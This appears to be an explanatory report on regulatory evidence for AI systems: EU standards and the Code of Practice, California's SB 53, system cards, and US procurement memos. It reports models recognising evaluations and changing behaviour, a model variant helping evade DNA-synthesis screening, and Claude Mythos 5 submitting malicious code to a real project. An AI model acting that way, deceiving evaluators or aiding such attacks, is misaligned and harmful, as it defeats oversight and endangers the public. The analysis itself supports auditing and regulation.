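| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published; reference in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Drafts |
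| Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |

The draft risk management standard went to national standards bodies for comment only in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). For the CV-ranking tool, the missing bias standard matters most, and the draft on computer vision will not fill that gap. Until a bias standard arrives, the provider has to describe in the file its own method for measuring discriminatory effects and defend it without a presumption of conformity.

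EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. A provider could follow it fully and still sell a tool that ranks people badly. The standard gives providers a clearer way to meet one article of the Act, but the requirements on data, accuracy and robustness still lack a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's announcement that EN 18286 "changes everything" is therefore too strong.

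The drafting also leaves a gap over Article 17. Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the standard was meant to give a presumption of conformity with that article. But for high-risk systems, Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, and Article 17 is in Section 3. The July amendment did not change that sentence, although it added a paragraph on joint standards for products that refers to a presumption for both sections. The lawmakers evidently expected the presumption to cover Article 17, but a provider's lawyer would want the wording fixed.

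The standards are late. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission asked for them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved it to August 2025, and that the standards bodies missed both dates. In the recitals of its amending regulation, the European Union gives this delay as one reason for changing the Act, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

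To speed up publication, the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip its final formal vote if the enquiry, the earlier round of national comments and voting, went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The bodies then hold comments from the enquiry for the next version. Providers get a standard sooner, but if a reviewer finds a real flaw during the enquiry, the standard may still be published with that flaw and give companies a presumption of conformity until it is revised.

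The committee's openness is also in dispute. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the diversity of the experts on JTC 21. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, supported the call for more transparency. The complaint also concerns substance, because if the bias standard eventually sets how large a gap between groups is tolerable, its drafters will have made a decision about discrimination that the Act leaves open.

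Providers of general-purpose models have a Code of Practice instead of harmonised standards, and it does not bring a presumption of conformity. Under the amended Article 42, a high-risk system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in that law's Article 12(1) also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate counts for

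ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a certificate against it gives no presumption of conformity. The certificate does not replace the Annex VI assessment, and it is not a notified body's certificate under Annex VII. A vendor that offers it as proof of compliance with the Act is overstating its legal effect.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has some use. Annex IV requires a provider that has not applied harmonised standards to list the other standards it used, and ISO/IEC 42001 belongs on that list. A certified company can probably reuse some of its procedures and records for Article 17. But a certificate for the organisation provides little evidence of whether version 3.2 of a ranking tool treats women and men alike.

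### When another company holds the evidence

The provider of a ranking tool often builds on someone else's language model and has never seen that model's tests. The amended Article 25(4) requires the provider and the supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amendment adds AI models to the supplies the article covers. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

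An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. If a company sets up a general office assistant to rank job applicants, it changes the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one and so takes on the provider's duties, including the technical file. The July amendment specifies that the assistant's original maker must then, where relevant, provide enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

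The maker can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system", and many general-purpose suppliers will presumably say so in their terms. An employer that ignores this restriction would have to provide the authorities with a full technical file, but would have no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it needs to write one. It could seek a written agreement under Article 25(4), but a supplier that has forbidden the use is unlikely to sign one. Buyers should agree with the supplier on the intended use and access to documents before they configure the system.

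### Whether providers can be trusted to assess themselves

Under Annex VI, the provider of the ranking tool chooses the test, sets the pass mark, judges the result and signs the declaration. A provider close to launch has an obvious reason to set a pass mark its product already meets. A Chinese provider also writes its own test questions, but it cannot choose the pass mark, and officials can test the service with their own questions before release.

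Defenders of self-assessment rely on the checks that authorities can make after a system is sold. A national market surveillance authority can demand the technical file and, where its task requires, full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can also obtain the source code if the data, documents and tests have proved insufficient and it needs the code to assess compliance. General EU product rules let it obtain a copy of the software under a cover identity and test it. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation, and can request a test of the system if the documentation is insufficient.

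If the system does not meet the requirements, the authority can order the provider to correct it or take it off the market. A provider that breaches its main obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Misleading an authority that has asked for information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent. The dated, signed reports then serve as evidence of what the provider knew on the day it declared the system compliant.

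These powers work only if authorities use them. A person injured by a faulty machine usually knows it, but a woman rejected for a job rarely learns that software ranked her 140th, let alone that it would have ranked a man with the same CV 90th. Complaints will therefore be a poor guide to which files authorities should examine. The European Union also acknowledges in its amending regulation that national governance and assessment frameworks are behind schedule. Authorities could make self-assessment much more credible by requesting a random sample of files each year and rerunning some of the tests.

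Liability law adds pressure, though less in hiring than elsewhere. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses or the product breaches mandatory safety requirements. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the maker of a diagnostic system could face claims, but someone who only lost a job opportunity cannot claim under it.

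That applicant would normally sue the employer for discrimination. EU law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts may be in the provider's test logs. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems in claims like this.

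The strongest argument for self-assessment is that outside certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the risks of these other systems. A recital of the Act gives this reason for limiting their role "at least in an initial phase". A compulsory certificate from an assessor who has never tested a ranking tool might be little better than the provider's own declaration. Article 43 lets the Commission extend Annex VII to hiring and the other self-assessed uses later, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity to assess them.

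## Safety reports on frontier models in Brussels and California

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also judge their own tests, but they have to explain that judgement to others. In the EU, a developer that follows the Code of Practice sends a confidential Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Both documents can describe the same model and tests, but the Model Report includes much more of the evidence.

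### What the AI Office receives

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code for these models and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

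Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused.

Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others. It then explains in its Model Report what it found and why it went ahead with the release.

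| Part of the Model Report | What the developer must include |
|---|---|
| Model description | Architecture, training, capabilities and tendencies; the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ; how the developer intends the model to behave, including its system prompt |
| Risk analysis | How the developer searched for risks; how each could lead to harm; estimates of probability and severity |
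| Evaluations | All results relevant to the risks, with methods, tasks and scoring; comparisons with human scores where they apply; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Mitigations | All safety measures and their limitations; protection against theft of the model |
| Justification for release | Detailed reasons why the risks are acceptable; the safety margin; foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would fail; how the company made the decision |
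| Outside evaluations | Available reports by independent evaluators, or a justification for having none |
| Future development | How the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months |

The random samples let officials see what a test looked like and whether the marking was fair, but five are too few to check a low failure rate. If a model gave a dangerous answer 2 percent of the time, five random outputs would include one in only about 10 percent of cases. An official would need about 150 outputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The Code lets the AI Office ask for a larger set, and the office should do so whenever a developer justifies a release by a low failure rate.

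The Code has each developer define its own risk tiers instead of setting a common pass mark. The tiers are measurable levels of capability, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for problems such as a test that failed to show the model's full ability. Its estimate of a risk can be as loose as "moderate". Two developers with identical results could therefore make opposite decisions and both follow the Code.

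The conditions under which the justification would fail are more useful to an official. For instance, a developer that relies on filters to make a model safe should list the discovery of a reliable way around them as a condition. If researchers later publish one and the developer does not update its report, the AI Office can ask why.

The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the release and describe any major changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the evaluation results, so the AI Office may not see them until three weeks after the model's release.

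After release, the developer has to update the report if something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident, access to new tools or a better test method. If the developer's own change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. The developer also sends the AI Office a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed. These triggers are much clearer than the "important update" that requires a repeat assessment under China's standard.

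Companies that build products on the model can ask the developer for documentation about the model's capabilities and limitations, but they have no right to the Model Report. The developer normally has 14 days to supply the documentation under the separate transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025, an unofficial copy of the full text). The provider of a CV-ranking tool could request information for its own technical file this way, although the developer can withhold trade secrets.

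### What following the Code proves

Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets providers of models with systemic risk "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. It gives a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with a harmonised standard, although some commentators write that code signatories have one too. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

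In the Code's objectives, which Zacherl reproduces, signatories likewise recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

Adherence to the Code still counts as evidence. A signatory can use a method the Commission has accepted as adequate, while a company outside the Code has to defend its own. The Commission has also said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, and Article 101 requires it to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. But a developer that assessed a model's cyber risk badly could not end an investigation by showing that it had signed. Officials would still need the Model Report to judge whether the developer had kept its commitments.

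The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office exercises them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is the same as for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. An official who doubts a Model Report therefore has a good reason to ask the same questions again in a formal request.

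How well the AI Office can use these powers depends on its staff. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the experts who led the drafting praised the people the office had hired but wanted its safety unit to grow to 100. They also complained that nobody there was assigned to follow trends at the frontier. A Model Report with all relevant results for a large model could run to hundreds of pages, and it is of little use if officials lack the time to question it. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the office uses the reports, because both the reports and officials' questions about them are confidential.

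### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in combined annual revenue with their affiliates. SB 53 does not require a developer to report on a very capable model trained with under 10^26 operations, but the developer may still have duties in the EU.

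A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The list omits mass manipulation, which the European Code covers.

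The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

| | Model Report under the European Code | Transparency report under SB 53 |
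|---|---|---|
| Reader | The AI Office | Anyone |
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods and samples | A summary |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, or a justification for having none | How far they took part |
| Reasons for release | A detailed justification for this model | No separate justification required |
| Permitted redactions | Only those that national security law requires | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance |
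| Obligation | Voluntary, as one way to show compliance with the Act | Mandatory |

The European Code also provides for public disclosure, but signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. California's law therefore gives customers without access to the AI Office's copy a stronger guarantee of seeing some information.

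SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in a system card. These cards began as voluntary publications, but large developers must now publish part of their content by law. The law sets no minimum sample size or level of detail, so a long technical card and a few pages of summaries could both comply. A developer that redacts its report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator can compare it with the published one.

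The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose a system card reported that a model refused 98 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, but the rate in the test logs was 90 percent. Under SB 53, California's attorney general would have to show that the error was material, and the developer could reply that it had relied in good faith on a faulty grading program. If the false figure concerned gender bias in hiring, SB 53 would not apply, although consumer protection law might.

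Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and far less for the leading ones. Developers may worry more about having to hand over test logs in court than about the fine.

A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its published framework. In an early allegation under this rule, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied any breach. According to Fortune, it called the wording of its framework ambiguous and argued that the safeguards were needed only when the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

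The dispute was over what a company had promised, and there was little disagreement about the test result. SB 53 makes a precise framework risky for the developer because outsiders can check the company's conduct against it. This gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, which are less useful to everyone else. Regulators could reduce this incentive by specifying the minimum a framework must say about thresholds and safeguards.

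New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's text but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

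The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of specific tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure. The later shift towards California's approach gave developers more consistent rules across the two states, but it dropped a requirement that would have been valuable to auditors.

### One biology test of GPT-6.2 Astra

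OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the card rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on OpenAI's scale, and "High", the level below, for biological and chemical capability and for AI self-improvement. These ratings describe what the model could do without safeguards. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, so the release decision depends on tests of the safeguards as well as the model.

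SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before its release and describes its work in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests measured whether an AI agent could get a sequence past this screening.

SecureBio used several variants of the model. Some had the production safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous biology requests. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers in others, so the only remaining protection was the model's training to refuse such requests. An unreleased "railfree" variant had neither protection.

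| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

The railfree variant scored 69.8 percent at evading the screening, slightly below the 72.8 percent scored by an earlier model, the railfree GPT-6 Astra. The ability was therefore considerable but not new. Unexpectedly, the first version without classifiers hardly ever refused, although earlier models had refused every request under the same conditions. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion, which could teach a user methods that work on a dangerous sequence.

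SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after it got access. By 6 November OpenAI had supplied an updated version that refused everything in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem, because the classifiers blocked every request and the product scored 100 percent both before and after the fix. The model's own refusals matter because an attacker may find a way around the classifiers, or OpenAI may switch them off for a trusted customer. The European Code reflects the same concern in its section on monitoring after release, where signatories commit to giving independent evaluators access to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed.

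The updated version's 100 percent score shows that OpenAI fixed the problem SecureBio reported. It is weaker evidence about requests outside the test, because OpenAI knew which behaviour SecureBio had found and the score comes from the same test. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of requests. No failures in 50 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent, and no failures in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3 percent. An auditor should read SecureBio's full technical report, which sets out its methods and limitations, before relying on the percentages.

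Some of SecureBio's other scores are easy to misread. The first version without classifiers scored about 61 percent on a test of practical virology, far above the expert baseline of 21.6 percent, but that score excludes questions the model refused. A model that answered only ten of 100 questions and got six right would score 60 percent, even though a user would have received only six correct answers. The measure is useful for judging what the model can do, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what help the released product gives.

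The test informed the release decision. The evasion score showed that the model needed safeguards, and the refusal results showed that both layers worked on the tested requests. OpenAI decided for itself how much remaining risk was acceptable.

The public sees mostly percentages for tests of this kind, because publishing the requests and the successful evasions would help an attacker. Under the Code, the AI Office is entitled to random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation relevant to a systemic risk. It could use these to check whether the refusals were real and whether the harmless substitutions had given away a usable method. SecureBio's public summary appeared on 2 December, so customers who adopted the model at launch did not have it.

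OpenAI separates the evaluations it uses to assess High and Critical capability from "additional informational assessments", which carry less weight. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test the company calls exploratory. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The sample is 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly.

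Using unpublished results is clever because the model cannot have learned the answers from published papers during training. However, with a sample this small, a model that predicted 14 of 21 independent results correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 45 to 83 percent. Results from the same laboratory may also resemble one another, which would widen that range. Bio-Probe can help decide what to investigate next, but a sample of this size could not support a release decision.

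### What system cards leave out

System cards from the leading developers are long, but length is a poor measure of completeness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's card, writes that many items "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but look as expected. When a card is written partly to protect against later criticism, an unusual result can be hard to find among dozens of routine ones.

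*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by a team based at Stanford University, scored major developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and business practices. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since the team had revised its indicators. The index covers much more than safety, including training data and energy use, so a company could score badly on it while reporting its safety tests well.

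*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in early 2026, addresses safety records more directly. It examined 30 AI agents and found no published internal safety test results for 25 of them. Only four had a system card specific to the agent. Many agents run on a model that has its own card, but Gringras's scaffold experiments showed how much a model's safety score can change when other software organises its work. Both indexes predate the releases of late 2026, so they provide a baseline for judging the new laws but cannot show what those laws have achieved.

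A developer may also spread its safety argument over several documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight claims to build its case on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. These include the claims that models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the card's alignment risk section an update given "as a delta", or difference from before. A reader who opens only the latest card can therefore miss the argument it updates.

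Anthropic also included a review by its own model, Claude, of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it is first-party work, and an auditor should not treat it as independent.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result helps predict a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves much the same way in both settings. Capable models often recognise when someone is testing them. If a model then becomes more careful, it will look safer in the system card than it is for customers. It may instead become more reckless because it assumes nothing real is at stake, and so look less safe than it is.

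Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable. For the system card, Anthropic ran automated audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice or action.

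cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level. The figures for three earlier models, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, were 36, 35 and 32 percent. The essay credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure test awareness, but finds the figures hard to interpret because of confusing wording and incomplete results. It also criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size.

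A low failure rate becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests. Suppose the audits found bad behaviour in 2 percent of transcripts, and the model behaved perfectly in the estimated 43 percent where awareness of being tested shaped its choices. All the bad behaviour would then come from the other 57 percent, where the rate would be 2 ÷ 0.57, or about 3.5 percent. If awareness shaped 90 percent of transcripts, the same 2 percent overall would mean a rate of 20 percent in the rest. This calculation is simplified, since weaker awareness may also affect behaviour and some scenarios look more like tests than others.

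The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty after one of its own tests of cyber abilities went wrong in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. The model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked separately, it often judged such an attack to be harmful.

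These replays are evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, although it may not have believed what the institute told it. They also show that questions about right and wrong are a poor substitute for tests of behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often wrote that they were in a test. The lower attack rates could therefore reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

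One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Tasks drawn from real use give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than scenarios written by a tester, but they include few of the rare, high-stakes situations that worry regulators most. The card also covers "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its evaluators will judge it, and includes outside alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

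Developers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers dampened internal signals linked to recognising tests and found that misaligned behaviour increased in some settings. This kind of experiment gives the estimate Cheema wants, but interfering with a model's internal signals may change its behaviour for other reasons.

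The European Code gives the AI Office a basis for asking about test awareness. It defines deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. In defining external validity (the degree to which results hold outside the test), it also suggests that developers document how the test environment differs from real use. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk assessment that test awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", and an official could ask for a numerical estimate of how prevalent it is.

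For example, a developer could run the same 1,000 tasks twice, once in an obvious test environment and once in a copy of a customer's system. If the model misbehaved 20 times in the test environment and 50 times in the copy, the gap would be 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The system card should report both rates, 2 percent in the obvious test and 5 percent in the realistic one.

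## US federal purchasing of language models

Since December 2025, US federal agencies seeking bids for a large language model have had to ask the vendor for a model, system or data card. The rule comes from memorandum M-26-04 of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets federal purchasing policy. A card that a developer wrote for the public can therefore become evidence in a contract dispute.

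M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two principles for language models the government buys. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means the model works as a nonpartisan tool, and its developer does not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

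Neither principle addresses help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, which take up much of a frontier developer's system card.

### What agencies must request

| Agencies must request | What it could show about safety tests |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Nothing directly; it describes appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| Model, system and/or data card | Often risks, mitigations and benchmark scores, but the memo prescribes no particular test |
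| End-user resources, such as tutorials and developer guides | Possibly warnings about known weaknesses |
| A way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles | Nothing before deployment; a general inbox is enough |

Only the card is likely to contain test results, and even the card might not. Because of the "and/or", a vendor could send just a data card that describes the training data and reports no tests. An official could still reject the bid's documents as inadequate, since the agency must obtain enough information to decide whether the model complies with the two principles. But that decision concerns truthfulness and neutrality, so a vendor that had never tested its chatbot for data leaks or resistance to hostile prompts could still meet the minimum.

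An agency can ask for more documentation if its planned use calls for it, for example when the public will use a chatbot. It can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, red teaming for bias, the methods and results of the vendor's bias evaluations, and benchmark scores on honesty and accuracy. It can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules, which would include China's national standard or the EU AI Act.

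Vought gives prompt pairs as an example of a bias test. The tester writes two versions of a request that differ only in political direction, such as speeches for stricter and looser gun laws, and compares the replies. A vendor might run 200 pairs and find that the model treats both versions alike in 182, refuses only the conservative version in 14, and refuses only the progressive version in four. If the model had no lean, a split at least that uneven among 18 one-sided refusals would occur only about 3 percent of the time. The vendor could truthfully report "91 percent consistent treatment" and leave out the evidence of a lean, so an agency that asks for results should also ask for the method and the counts.

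Prompt pairs work better for questions of value than for questions of fact. A truthful model should treat "explain why vaccines cause autism" and "explain why vaccines do not cause autism" differently, so a test suite that rewarded equal treatment of this pair would lower the model's score for following the first principle.

Unlike China's standard, M-26-04 sets no pass marks. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

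### Where the duty to test for safety comes from

Federal agencies' duty to test an AI system before using it comes mainly from M-25-21, an OMB memo of April 2025. The memo sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services. Before using such a system, an agency must complete an AI impact assessment and test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the vendor will not give the agency access to the underlying model, the agency can query the system and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

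A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to write contracts that let them carry out those practices, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission.

The two memos overlap only partly. A chatbot that drafts press releases falls under M-26-04 but is probably not high-impact under M-25-21. A statistical model that decides who gets a disability benefit is high-impact, but because it is not a language model, M-26-04 applies to it only if the agency chooses. The standard M-26-04 documents will not necessarily include safety test records, so an official who wants them for a language model should cite M-25-21 or request them separately in the contract.

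### Resellers and integrators

Agencies often buy a model from a company that did not build it. A typical purchase might involve a developer that trained the model, an integrator that used it to build a tool for summarising case files, and a reseller that holds the federal contract. The developer has the tests of the model, and the integrator may have tests of the tool. The reseller may have only a price list and a link to the developer's website.

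Vought asks agencies to take into account that the information they can get through a third party depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires a written agreement on sharing information for high-risk systems.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, gives the most detailed account of the problem from the sellers' side in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It says that most contractors integrate or use language models but do not own them. Such a contractor has no access to the developer's internal testing methods and "cannot produce documentation it does not possess". Large developers also sell on standard terms that a single reseller can't renegotiate.

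According to the same comments, an integrator can document how it configured the prompts, how it checked the component that retrieves documents, and what it found when it sampled outputs. An agency should insist on these records because they describe the product it is buying, while the developer's card may cover only the model itself. M-26-04 allows agencies to ask vendors to disclose the filters, prompts and fine-tuning they have added, but does not require agencies to ask.

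The coalition also wants contractors to be able to rely on documents that developers already publish or supply, such as SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and authorisation packages from FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. Those documents help buyers judge how a company protects data, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a model invents facts or refuses dangerous requests. The coalition's better suggestion is that the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, could negotiate terms with the main developers itself and publish a list of approved suppliers. The GSA would have far more leverage over a developer than hundreds of resellers do, and it could collect the test records once for all agencies.

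### The Department of Energy's version

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter dated 8 May, gives its contracting officers instructions and a contract clause for implementing the OMB memo. It calls for considerably more testing than OMB's minimum.

Before the department seeks bids, the office that wants the system must complete an impact assessment and rate the system's impact as low, moderate or high. A high-impact system needs legal review, cybersecurity approval and the chief AI officer's written agreement before the contract award. Solicitations should state minimum accuracy and performance thresholds and require a plan for bias testing. Before operational use, the system must undergo validation testing for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities and robustness.

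The attached clause, which binds the vendor, is narrower than these instructions. It requires the vendor to conduct and document evaluations for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, and to provide summary results on request. The vendor must also describe its red teaming before deployment if the government asks, and confirm at least once a year that the system still complies, unless the government sets another schedule. The clause does not set an accuracy threshold or require testing for security vulnerabilities before deployment. The contract will include thresholds only if the contracting officer puts them in the statement of work.

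The clause also leaves unclear who writes the bias test. It refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which could mean that the vendor picks the prompts or that the department does. The parties should settle this before they sign.

The letter does not yet cover management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the national laboratories. The Department of Energy says research and development makes it harder to decide which models the policy should cover, and promises further guidance. For now, the clause does not apply to some of the department's most technically demanding uses of AI.

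### What the word "material" changes

A contract requirement is material if it is important enough to affect whether the seller is eligible or gets paid. M-26-04 advises agencies to label its documentation requirements material. The Department of Energy does so in its clause, which obligates the government to accept and pay for the work only if the seller complies with the two principles and supplies the documents.

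Suppose a vendor reports that it tested 500 prompt pairs and found no significant bias, when it tested only 50. If the report were only a page on the vendor's website, a disappointed customer might complain or go elsewhere. But the department's clause requires the vendor to provide documented evaluations in return for payment, so each time it sends an invoice, it is requesting payment under a contract it has not fully performed.

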